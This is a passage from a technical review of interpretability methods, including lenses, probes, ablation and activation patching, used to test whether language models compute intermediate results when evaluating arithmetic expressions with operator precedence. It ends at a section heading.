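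Changing the order of operations makes memorised answers useless. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2025) told models to add before multiplying, so that 3 + 2 × 4 becomes 20 instead of 11. The researchers built five sets of 200 expressions. The table shows the models' accuracy on three of these sets when the prompt contained no solved examples.

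| Model | One level of brackets | Two levels, long groups | Three levels, short groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5% | 13.3% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 94.7% | 46.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 70.5% | 14.8% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 95.5% | 36.0% | 31.5% |

Ten solved examples, chosen from simple problems that Gemini 2.0 Flash had failed, raised its score from 63.5% to 96.7% on the easiest set, but to only 19% on the set with two levels and long groups. The layout of the prompt also affected its score considerably.

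The results for one level of brackets suggest that the two reasoning models could mostly override the familiar convention. The lower figures are harder to interpret, because long nested expressions are difficult under any rule. Running the same expressions under ordinary precedence would show how much of the drop comes from the new precedence rule. Fioravanti and colleagues also asked the models to work step by step, so their results show how well the models apply a stated rule in writing, not how they order operations within a forward pass. The models date from early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

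### Keeping only the items the model gets right

Before looking inside a model, researchers often discard every expression that it answers wrongly. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues created 8,547 prompts in six forms and kept the 4,401 (51%) that the model answered correctly. One reason is that a wrong answer may come from a run in which the model did no sensible calculation, and including such runs in an average obscures the calculation done in the others. Many interventions also need a correct answer to start from, since they measure how far a change moves the model away from it.

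Keeping only the expressions that a model answers correctly can remove the cases where it followed a different rule. If a model evaluates 51 out of 100 expressions like 4 + 3 × 5 in tree order and the other 49 from left to right, only the 51 pass this filter, and even a perfect measurement will then find tree order every time. That result would show only that the model uses tree order when it gets these expressions right, which is nearly true by construction. On (4 + 3) × 5, the filter doesn't remove the answers of a model that ignores the brackets and works from left to right, because that also gives 35.

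The filter can also break the matching. If a model gets 4 + 3 × 5 right and (4 + 3) × 5 wrong, dropping only the second leaves the first without its partner, and across the test set the two groupings may then contain different numbers. It is better to drop the whole family and report how many items of each form remain.

The discarded items, which the model gets wrong, are also worth measuring. If the model answers 35 to 4 + 3 × 5 by working left to right, it should compute 7 first and then use it. Finding that 7 would be good evidence that the method can detect more than one procedure. Otherwise, the simplest way to limit the filter's effect is to choose expressions that the model rarely gets wrong, like the three-number sums that Llama-3-8B gets right more than 99% of the time.

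## Reading intermediate results out of the activations

Once a model reliably answers 35 to (4 + 3) × 5, a researcher can look for the intermediate result, 7, in its activations. In Llama-3-8B, the residual stream at the equals sign is a vector of 4,096 numbers. An intermediate result is usually spread across many of these numbers and mixed with other information at that position, so researchers need a tool to decode it. The tools differ mainly in how much processing they add. A tool can miss a 7 that is there if it adds almost none, or produce a 7 that the model never computed if it adds a lot.

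### The logit lens

The simplest tool reuses the model's own last step, in which the model normalises the last layer's vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same to a vector from an earlier layer:

scores = W · norm(h)

Here h is the residual stream at one position after some layer, and W is the output matrix. A token's score measures how well its row of W lines up with the normalised vector, and sorting the scores ranks the whole vocabulary. For (4 + 3) × 5 =, a researcher computes this ranking from the vector at the equals sign after each layer and records the ranks of 7 and 35. After the last layer, the ranking is the model's prediction, so 35 should be at the top. If the model uses tree-order evaluation, 7 should rank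 near the top after some earlier layer, before 35 outranks it.

Training fits W only to the last layer's vectors, so applying it to vectors from middle layers may not give sensible readings. It often does, because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it.

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied the lens to sums such as 306 + 136 in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers. They read each layer twice, after the attention heads had added their output and again after the MLP had. Number tokens began to appear among the top candidates around layer 9 but had little to do with the answer. The correct sum emerged only around layers 35 to 40, or as early as layer 26 when all the numbers were below 100.

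Their results also show that the lens can miss operands the model uses. After attention, the first operand topped the ranking in some layer for 49% of the sums, and the second operand did so for 45%. In 64% of cases, only one of the two ever reached the top. Yet the model was good at these sums, which require both operands. Baeumel and colleagues infer that the other operand was present in a form that the lens can't decode.

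They then tried three operands, as in 75 + 16 − 48, and the model got at most 12% right. In 62% of these problems the lens found one operand or none, and they suggest that the model failed because too little of the input reached the last position. They may be right, but the lens also misses operands in problems the model gets right, so its misses are weak evidence that the operands were absent in the problems the model gets wrong.

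### Correcting the lens for each layer

Vectors in early layers may store the same information in a different format. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a matrix J for each layer:

scores = W · norm(J h)

To get J, they measure how a small change to the vector at that layer changes the final vectors at the same position and later ones, then average over 1,000 samples of text. They call the result the Jacobian lens. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the vector unchanged. They compared the two lenses on Claude models, using prompts with known intermediate results, and counted how often the intermediate result appeared among the top tokens in any layer. The Jacobian lens did substantially better on order-of-operations prompts.

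Gurnee and colleagues applied this lens to Claude Opus 4.5 as it correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 at first improved together. They separated about 71% of the way through the layers, and 21 reached the top first. 42 followed after about another 8% of the layers, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. This is good evidence that the model passed through intermediate results within a single forward pass. It doesn't show whether the model follows precedence, because working from left to right also gives 21, 42 and 49. The expression 7 + 2 * ( 4 + 17 ) would be a better test, since a left-to-right procedure would first compute 7 + 2 = 9.

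For the tuned lens, researchers train a separate linear map for each layer to match the model's final output as closely as possible. It predicts that output better than the other two lenses, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer, which is a drawback when looking for intermediate results. On (4 + 3) × 5, it might show 35 in layer after layer even if the model computed 7 first.

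All three lenses produce single tokens, which limits them in models that split numbers into digits. Gurnee and colleagues also built a version for longer words. It needs a list of the words in advance, and it sometimes skips ahead too.

Small numbers may pose a further difficulty. Swapping the Jacobian lens's direction for one country with its direction for another changed the model's answers to questions about the country almost every time. The same swap with number words failed in all 48 trials at normal strength. One proposed explanation is that the model's working representation of small integers doesn't line up with the directions for the number tokens. If that is right, a model could compute with a 7 that none of these lenses would rank highly.

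### Inserting the vector into another prompt

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) uses a language model to decode the vector instead of a matrix. For example, the researcher runs the model on (4 + 3) × 5 = and saves the vector at the equals sign from layer 15. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's vector with the saved one at a chosen layer, lets the remaining layers run and reads off the next token. The researcher can also transform the saved vector before inserting it, which helps if the second prompt runs on a different model.

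The output depends on the second prompt. One that repeats each item, such as "cat → cat; 12 → 12; blue → blue; ?", encourages the model to name whatever the inserted vector represents. Across four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that from layer 10 upwards this prompt predicted the model's next token better than the logit lens or the tuned lens. As with the tuned lens, though, a tool that finds the final answer early may not be good at finding the intermediate 7.

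Other prompts require the model to do more with the inserted vector. For example, inserting the vector for a country in place of X in "The capital of X is" tests whether the model can get the capital from it. The vector may contain only the country, with the later layers supplying the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that processing after the insertion can add information, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the vector held all the information in the answer. However, no more information can come from the original prompt, because the vector has been cut off from it.

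If the saved vector holds a 4, a 3 and a plus sign but no 7, the layers after the insertion point could still do the addition. A vector inserted at layer 5 of a 32-layer model passes through 27 more layers that could do this. If it is inserted at the very end, only the output step remains, and the method is the same as the logit lens. One way to check whether the later layers are adding the numbers is to save vectors from a prompt that mentions 4 and 3 but gives no reason to add them, and count how often the model outputs 7.

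### Tools that answer in sentences

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In principle, one could ask it for the value of the bracketed part of an arithmetic expression. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B. Each oracle was trained on about a million examples.

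*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. An oracle that recovers "(4 + 3) × 5" can easily add 4 and 3 itself. It would then answer 7 whether or not the model under study had computed it. The wording of the answer doesn't help either, because an oracle's plain-text answers don't show how certain it is, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out.

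Natural language autoencoders describe activations in text without needing a question about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other produces an approximation of the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow a close reconstruction, and the reconstructed activations account for 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals.

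This objective doesn't require the text to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations usually get the theme right but can invent details. For example, an explanation of a passage about a dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. This is a serious weakness when testing the order of operations, because an explanation could correctly describe a bracketed sum but wrongly give its value as 8.

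*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) scored competing explanations of an activation by how well they reconstructed it. The true explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that standard training makes explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Their own training method adds such details more slowly. For now, these tools are better at suggesting what to look for than at establishing that an activation contains a particular number.

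### Looking for steps in a model that repeats its layers

Huginn-3.5B is a natural place to look for intermediate results because it reuses some of its layers. Each token's vector goes through two opening blocks, then several times through the same four blocks, and finally through two closing blocks. With 16 rounds, the vector goes through 68 blocks, counting repeats. On 2 * 3 + 1, the model could compute 6 in an early round and 7 in a later one.

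In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 2,000 one-digit problems from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Huginn got 19% right when told to give only the answer. For the internal measurements, they kept only the 67 problems that it answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits.

They then tracked the ranks of both results from round to round, along with the rank of the word "the" for comparison. Both results rose quickly in the first few rounds, with the final result ahead, whereas the intermediate result should have risen first if Huginn worked in steps. Around the sixth round the two results swapped ranks in most examples. Lu and colleagues think this could mean that the model re-evaluates its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they left the question open.

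The readings depended heavily on the block and the lens. Besides the logit lens, Lu and colleagues used a "coda lens", which passes the vector through the two closing blocks before the output step. In one example, the logit lens applied to the fourth repeated block gave "inc", "unity" and "friendships" among its top five tokens, while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 for the same vector. For the first repeated block, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". A researcher who used only one lens on one block might have concluded that Huginn wasn't doing arithmetic.

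For the main comparison they chose, for each lens, a block whose readings were interpretable and agreed best with the final prediction. That choice probably favours the final result, although the other blocks showed no sequence of steps either. The word "the" is also a weak baseline. A model predicting a digit will rank almost any digit above "the", so comparing the intermediate result with the other eight digits would have been a better test of whether it stood out. The selection rules didn't exclude problems such as (5 − 2) + 3, where the intermediate result is also an operand.

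Lu and colleagues found little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning in Huginn, but they say their results do not definitively rule it out, since it may be too subtle or distributed for their tools to detect. Huginn is also poor at arithmetic, so its failure to show clear steps is weak evidence about models that get such problems right nearly every time.

### Probes and where they came from

Lenses are tied to the model's vocabulary. A probe isn't, because the researcher chooses a quantity, collects vectors from many expressions for which its value is known, and fits a small model that predicts the value from the vector. The simplest kind is linear:

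prediction = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the vector, and b is a constant. A probe can find a number stored in a format unrelated to its token, as long as the researcher knows which number to look for.

*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'* by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), the study of recurrent networks described earlier, was the first to use probes to compare procedures for arithmetic. It is more useful as history of the method than as evidence about today's models. Its best network had a memory of only 15 numbers and learned to evaluate expressions from 15,000 examples, each containing one, two, four, five or seven numbers.

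Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict the tree-order value at every symbol and another to predict the running total. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, longer than any the network had trained on, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and 0.52 with the tree-order values. Another probe tested whether the network kept track of when to subtract instead of add. It was right at least 98% of the time for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for nine.

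The comparison is more informative than either correlation alone, since both probes were of the same type and drew on the same network states. But the running total fitted very well only when the brackets nested to the left, as in ((3 − 2) + 5) − 4. It fitted poorly when they nested to the right, as in 4 − (5 + (3 − 2)), which is odd because all the brackets in a right-nested expression close at the end, so a network keeping a running total never has to go back to an earlier sign. The readings also drifted gradually from symbol to symbol, whereas a true running total changes only when a new number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly approximated a running total.

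### How a probe can do the sum itself

The probes were linear so that they would read out what the network has computed rather than perform a complex calculation of their own. This precaution isn't enough for addition, which a linear probe can do itself.

Suppose the vector h at the equals sign holds the 4 and the 3 separately, and the model has never added them. Then there is a list of weights u that reads the first number, and another list v that reads the second:

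u · h = 4 and v · h = 3

Adding the two lists gives a new linear probe, and it reads the sum:

(u + v) · h = 4 + 3 = 7

This works for any pair of numbers that the vector stores in this way. Training will easily find these weights, and the probe will score perfectly even though the model does not represent the 7 itself. The same doubt applies to the running total in Hupkes and colleagues' study, since it is just the sum of the numbers so far, each with its correct sign.

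Multiplication is harder for a linear probe, but still possible. For whole numbers from 1 to 9, the best linear approximation to a × b is 5a + 5b − 25. It gives exactly 15 for 3 × 5, but 65 instead of 81 for 9 × 9. It explains 88% of the variance in the products, so a probe could get that score from a vector that holds only the two factors. If the vector stores each number in its own direction, a linear classifier can even get every product right by adding the logarithms of the factors.

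Linear probes recover sums more easily than products, which can bias tests of the order of operations. In 4 + 3 × 5, a probe can get 7 (4 + 3) from the operands alone more easily than 15 (3 × 5). A researcher who recovers the 7 more accurately than the 15 might conclude that the model works from left to right, when the probe itself has added 4 and 3.

### Controls

The best protection is to count the rival intermediate results as well as the expected one, in both halves of a matched pair. The table shows what each number would mean.

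| Number found | In (4 + 3) × 5 | In 4 + 3 × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | tree order or left to right | left to right or a running total |
| 15 | brackets ignored, or distribution | tree order or a running total |
| 20 | distribution | none of these procedures |
| 13 | none of these procedures | none of these procedures |

If the model evaluates both expressions in tree order, 7 should be easier to find in the first and 15 in the second. Comparing each number with itself across the pair is safer than comparing 7 with 15 in one expression. A lens may rank 7 above 15 because small numbers are more common in text, but that bias is much the same in both expressions. If a probe finds 7 equally well in both, either the model adds 4 and 3 regardless of the grouping or the probe is computing the sum itself.

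The 13 in the table stands for a random number, included for comparison. Such comparisons matter most when a researcher counts a result as found if it enters the top ten in any layer, because when a model predicts a digit, its top ten may include most of the digits. For a probe, a good comparison is a quantity that no sensible procedure would produce, such as twice the first number minus the second. A linear probe can read 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 as easily as 4 + 3 = 7 from a vector that stores 4 and 3 separately. If it reads both equally well, its success with 7 shows only that the vector contains the operands.

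Probes also need to be tested on pairs of operands that were not in their training data. With operands from 1 to 9, each pair of values for a and b occurs in nine expressions of the form a + b × c, so splitting the expressions at random leaves practically every pair in the training data. A flexible probe can then memorise the label 7 for the pair 4 and 3. Holding out all nine expressions for some pairs prevents this, but a linear probe can still do the addition itself, because the weights that add 4 and 3 also add new pairs.

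A researcher can find out how much the probe does by itself by training the same kind of probe where the model has had no chance to compute anything. Darade and Thorat (2026) did this in two ways in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained small transformers to find a chosen digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the digit's position, counted from zero on the right, the textbook method is to compute B<sup>D</sup>, divide N by it, drop the fraction and take the remainder after division by B. The models answered correctly for 99.83% of unseen combinations of number and base.

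Linear probes recovered the steps of the textbook method almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 for B<sup>D</sup> and 0.96 for the quotient N/B<sup>D</sup>, where 1 is a perfect score. When Darade and Thorat tried to predict the same quantities directly from N, B and D, they scored only 0.25 and 0.50, which suggested that the probes had found something the models had computed. But when they probed untrained networks with random weights, the intermediate quantities were already substantially readable, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Random layers mix the inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can combine those mixtures into quantities that the network never learned to compute.

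Finally, they tested whether the trained models used the quotient. The probes had read it best at the position of D, so they replaced what the answer positions received from there with the corresponding information from another prompt. When the other prompt had a different N or a different B, none of the answers changed, although either change would have altered the quotient. When it had a different D, the models gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions were therefore taking the digit's position from there and not using the quotient, although the probes had read it well.

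## Changing the activations to see what the answer depends on

A probe applies weights fitted by the researcher to a vector, but the model's later layers apply their own. If those layers don't respond to the direction that encodes the 7, the 7 has no effect on the answer to (4 + 3) × 5, however clearly the probe decodes it. Darade and Thorat's unused quotient was an example. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that the same happens with language, where a probe may decode a grammatical property such as a word's part of speech very well even though the model doesn't use it to make its predictions.

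To find out whether the model uses the 7, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the reasoning with a network that computes x + y + z. If one part of the network holds x + y and the rest uses that value, then replacing that part's activations with those from a run on x′, y′ and z′ should change the output to x′ + y′ + z.

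### Removing a component

The crudest change is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative to see what then fails. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and not necessarily neutral.

The trouble is easier to see if we split a component's output into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads:

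output = average over many prompts + variation for this prompt

Suppose a head pushes the model towards number tokens on every arithmetic prompt, and also carries the value of the first operand. The push is part of the head's average output across prompts, while the operand's value makes the output vary around that average. Zero ablation removes both, so the model might answer with a word, and the researcher might wrongly attribute the error to the missing operand. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, which keeps the push and removes only the variation.

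Replacing activations with zeros can also give later layers vectors unlike any in training, and those layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two methods and found that zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

Mean ablation also has problems. The average depends on which prompts go into it, and sometimes on the token position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, averages over 20,000 samples separately for each position. The average can also carry information. If a model stores the numbers 1 to 9 at equal steps along a line, their average is the vector for 5, and the model may calculate with a 5. Resample ablation avoids this by using the component's output from another randomly chosen prompt.

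With any of these replacements, a collapse in accuracy shows that the model needed the component, but it doesn't show what the component did. An ablation that breaks (4 + 3) × 5 could have removed the 7, the 5 or the information that the task is a multiplication. If accuracy holds, the model may still normally use the component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its job. In one study it cites, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

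It is also possible to remove one quantity and leave the rest of the vector alone. For a probe direction w of length 1, the edited vector is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes removing a property's direction from the activations as a test of whether the model's behaviour depends on that property. This test can mislead for sums, because a linear probe can add 4 and 3 itself. If the vector stores them as 4u + 3v, where u and v are perpendicular directions, the probe for the sum points halfway between u and v. Removing that direction leaves 0.5u − 0.5v, which preserves only the difference between the operands. The model will then fail on (4 + 3) × 5 even if it computes 4 × 5 + 3 × 5 and never needs the 7.

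### A worked patching example

Activation patching replaces activations with those from another run, so that the model still receives a sensible value, only a different one. To apply it to (4 + 3) × 5, a researcher would

1. run the model on (6 + 2) × 9 = and save its activations;
2. run it on (4 + 3) × 5 =, and at one chosen layer and position overwrite the vector with the saved one;
3. let the remaining layers run, and read the answer.

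The numbers are chosen so that each outcome gives a different answer.

| Answer | Calculation | What the patch moved |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 7 × 5 | nothing that the answer depends on |
| 40 | 8 × 5 | the content of the bracket |
| 63 | 7 × 9 | the multiplier |
| 72 | 8 × 9 | everything |

Any other number suggests that the patch has damaged the calculation. The probability of 35 would fall in every row but the first, which is a reason to look at the answer itself as well as the size of that fall. More generally, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different measures, and different ways of altering the prompt, could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

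The possible answers depend on where the patch goes. At the closing parenthesis, the saved vector comes from "(6 + 2)" and can't contain the 9, so the outcomes to look for are 35 and 40. At the equals sign, a patch in a very early layer should leave the answer at 35, because that position doesn't yet hold information about the numbers. A patch in a very late layer should give 72, because the position already holds the finished answer. Researchers therefore repeat the patch at every layer. Yan (2026) did this in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, patching the last token of three-digit sums in Llama-3-8B. The saved run's answer never transferred with the vector at layers up to 16, and always did from layer 17 onwards.

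Some patches make the model answer 40 for uninteresting reasons. For example, overwriting every position inside the bracket before the first layer is the same as typing (6 + 2) × 5.

An answer of 35 is weak evidence too. The model might store a 7 at the closing parenthesis and also retrieve the 4 and the 3 separately at the equals sign, so if one route is changed, the other could still produce 35. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such redundancy to an OR gate. They also stress that patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here have the same brackets and operators, so the patch can't identify the components that handle grouping, and a strict left-to-right procedure would also give 40.

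Patching activations from a run on 6 + 2 × 9 into a run on 4 + 3 × 5 can give different answers, depending on what the patch transfers. The answer stays at 19 if it transfers nothing and becomes 24 if it transfers everything. If it transfers only the product, the model computes 4 + 18 = 22. A model might also keep a running total, 4 + 3 = 7, and later correct it by subtracting 3 and adding 15. If the patch changes only that total, from 7 to 8, the answer is 8 − 3 + 15 = 20.

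### Did the 8 move, or the 6 and the 2?

An answer of 40 shows that the patched vector carried enough information to determine the bracket's value. The vector could contain the sum, 8, or it could contain the 6 and the 2 separately. In the second case, later layers could add the two numbers before multiplying by 5, or multiply each by 5 and then add, since 30 + 10 is also 40. Using other numbers doesn't help to tell these possibilities apart, because the pair always leads to the same answer as its sum.

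The remedy is to swap less. If R is a matrix whose columns are a few perpendicular directions of length 1, the edit

h′ = h + R (Rᵀ h<sub>source</sub> − Rᵀ h)

replaces what the vector contains along those directions and leaves the rest as it was. If the directions encode the sum and nothing else, the vector keeps its 4 and its 3 but now has an 8 where the 7 was. A model that uses the sum will answer 40, and a model that works from the operands will still answer 35.

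A researcher doesn't know these directions in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which trains R so that the swap produces the predicted answers as often as possible. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, and it should come from numbers that R wasn't trained on.

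This swap can give the expected answer even if the model doesn't add the operands first. If the vector holds only the two operands, training may find the direction halfway between them. Swapping a 7 for an 8 along that direction turns 4 and 3 into 4.5 and 3.5, and a model that multiplies each operand by 5 before adding could still reach 22.5 + 17.5 = 40. So the operands need a separate swap at the same layer. If the model no longer uses them, that swap should not change the answer.

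In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of swap on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the month or the number of months changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the result worked 100% of the time, so the model had combined the two inputs in that MLP.

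The model had produced the number 14 but had not yet converted it to February. Feucht and colleagues copied the activations in the result's subspace from month questions into plain additions. The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were too large by exactly 100) and never gave a month. Copying from 6 + 8 = into a month question made it answer February. Even when the model got the month question wrong, as with twenty months after October, copying into an addition produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. This is good evidence that a large model can compute an intermediate result at the last token and convert it in later layers. However, the conversion is not a second operator in an expression, so the experiment does not test precedence.

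An experiment with two real operations was less conclusive. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 3B solved examples of a rule such as 2(x + 10) or 2(x + 100), followed by a new x. The logit lens showed intermediate results for some rules and not for others, even where the arithmetic was nearly the same. Khandelwal and Pavlick then copied whole vectors from runs on 2(x + 10) into runs on 2(x + 100). This mostly pushed the model towards the answer from the source run, which is 60 when x = 20. They suggest that the vector perhaps held only the finished answer. But a vector holding the sum, 30, would also have led to 60, because both rules end by doubling. Copying into runs on 3(x + 100) would have distinguished the two explanations, since the finished answer would give 60 and the sum would give 90.

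In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (X, Y and Z). They then looked for subspaces that held each possible partial sum (X + Y, Y + Z and X + Z). They could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, but none fitted fully. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network doesn't pass from one state to the next in clean steps, and that at a given layer it may be further along on some inputs than on others. A researcher who tested only X + Y might have mistaken the partial fit for a noisy left-to-right procedure.

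### All for One: how little computation is enough?

In *All for One*, Mamidanna and colleagues removed as much of the model's computation as they could without causing wrong answers, rather than looking for an intermediate result. They worked mainly on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both have 32 layers, and developed their method on A + B + C.

The first of their two techniques, context-aware mean ablation, makes each token wait before it receives anything specific from the others. After a chosen number of layers, they replace the vector at each position with an average:

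new vector at position t = average of the vectors at t over prompts with the same token at t and other numbers elsewhere

In 4 + 3 + 5, for example, the vector at the 3 becomes an average over prompts such as 17 + 3, 51 + 3 and 88 + 3. The average still encodes that the token is a 3 and the second number in a sum, but it no longer depends on the 4, so if the model had stored the intermediate sum 7 there, the replacement removes it.

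The average has to be taken over similar contexts, in this case sums. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways to keep the tokens from exchanging information in the early layers, including copying each token's initial vector forward, averaging over random tokens, and letting each token attend only to itself and the start of the text. With all four, the reduced model got nothing right. If they had tried only one of these, they might have concluded that the numbers must interact in the early layers.

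Attention-based peeking, their other technique, controls which positions can pass information to which in a chosen layer. It keeps the selected connections and blocks the rest the same way the model already blocks attention to later positions. Every position can still attend to the marker at the start of the text, because blocking that ruined the model's performance.

They then cut the model down in three steps:

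1. They lengthened the waiting period one layer at a time. Llama-3-8B coped with 15 layers of waiting and collapsed at 16.
2. In the layers after that, they stopped every token except the last from receiving information from the others. Performance didn't drop.
3. They shortened the period in which the last token could receive information. Two layers were enough, numbers 15 and 16 when counting from zero.

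In the remaining 15 layers, the computation at the last token no longer uses information from the other tokens. Yan found the same cutoff for two-number sums in Llama-3-8B, which needs attention through layer 17 (counting from one) but not after it.

To measure what was left, Mamidanna and colleagues used circuit faithfulness, the share of the full model's correct answers that the circuit also gets right. The table shows circuit faithfulness and the full model's accuracy for the three-number expressions.

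| Expression | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Its circuit's faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Its circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 0.995 | 99.8% | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 0.944 | 95.6% | 0.974 |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 0.995 | 95.6% | 0.983 |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 0.312 | 97.7% | 0.967 |

Few of the 64 attention heads in the two layers do the transferring. With the 59 least important removed, the circuit still got 95.5% of A + B + C problems right. Of the remaining five, one in layer 16 attends mostly to the first number, and two in layer 15 attend to the second and the third. The full model was still 98.8% accurate with 59 heads removed from those layers, and the same five mattered most. Cutting the last token's access to the other tokens in layer 15 alone also caused a large drop in the full model's accuracy on every task.

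The circuit still works with some changes of wording, solving every problem of the form "The sum of A and B is" that the full model solved. But on short word problems about cookies, its faithfulness was only 0.005 for addition and 0.020 for subtraction, and on lines of Python code it was 0.001 and 0.020, although the full model got at least 99% of all these right. Mamidanna and colleagues think the model needs additional components to understand such prompts. Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, fitted the pattern less well. They allowed less waiting, needed seven or eight layers of transfer, and with the circuit alone kept only 62% and 65% of their correct answers on plain A + B.

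### The odd case of A − B + C

Llama-3-8B gets only 29.6% of A − B + C problems right, and the circuit keeps less than a third of those correct answers. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model may have no consistent method for these problems, which would explain both figures. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain why the circuit keeps so few correct answers, since the model also does poorly on A − B − C and the circuit keeps nearly all of its correct answers there.

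The Llama-3-8B row is the most interesting in the table for a study of the order of operations, because the model does well on the two forms where grouping makes no difference and worse on the two where it does. A + B + C and A + B − C give the same result whichever operation is done first, but A − B + C and A − B − C don't, as the earlier test items 9 − 4 + 2 and 9 − 4 − 2 showed. Sorting the model's wrong answers would show whether they are grouping errors or just subtraction errors. Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same architecture, doesn't have this problem.

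### What the circuit rules out

Llama doesn't need to compute A + B at B's position and store the result there before adding C. In the circuit, no information about A can reach B's position, yet the circuit still gets 99.5% of the full model's correct answers on A + B + C.

The full model may still add A and B early as well as at the end, since a sufficient circuit needn't be all that the model does. The matching heads make a wholly different method unlikely, but they don't rule out an extra early sum. A patch could test for one by copying the vector at B's position from 6 + 2 + 9 into 4 + 3 + 5, in a layer before the transfer. The answer stays at 12 if nothing moves from B's position, becomes 11 if only the 2 moves, and becomes 13 if the model had stored 6 + 2 = 8 there and uses it.

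The circuit also doesn't show what happens at the last token, where 15 layers remain after the transfer. The model could add A and B in one layer and C in a later one, or combine all three at once. The heads weakly suggest a different order, because those that attend to B and C are one layer earlier than the one that attends to A. *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models* (Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to three-number sums in Pythia-12B and could read both a + b and b + c at the equals signs, in late layers. A strictly left-to-right procedure doesn't need b + c. Nobody patched either partial sum there, so the answer may not depend on either. Li and colleagues report that, for some expressions with mixed operators, the final result does depend on an intermediate result at the last token.

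Sums and differences also need intermediate results the least, because a model can give each number a plus or minus sign and add them all at once. It can't do that for (4 + 3) × 5. Mamidanna and colleagues didn't test any three-number expressions with × or brackets, and on a single multiplication, A × B, their circuit's faithfulness was only 0.710 in Llama-3-8B and 0.503 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Finally, they average over expressions with different numbers but the same operators, so the last token's vector after the 15 waiting layers can still encode that the expression has the form A − B + C and how its parts group. The circuit shows that the model can do without the specific numbers until layer 15, but it may have worked out the grouping well before that.

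## How models carry out a single addition or multiplication

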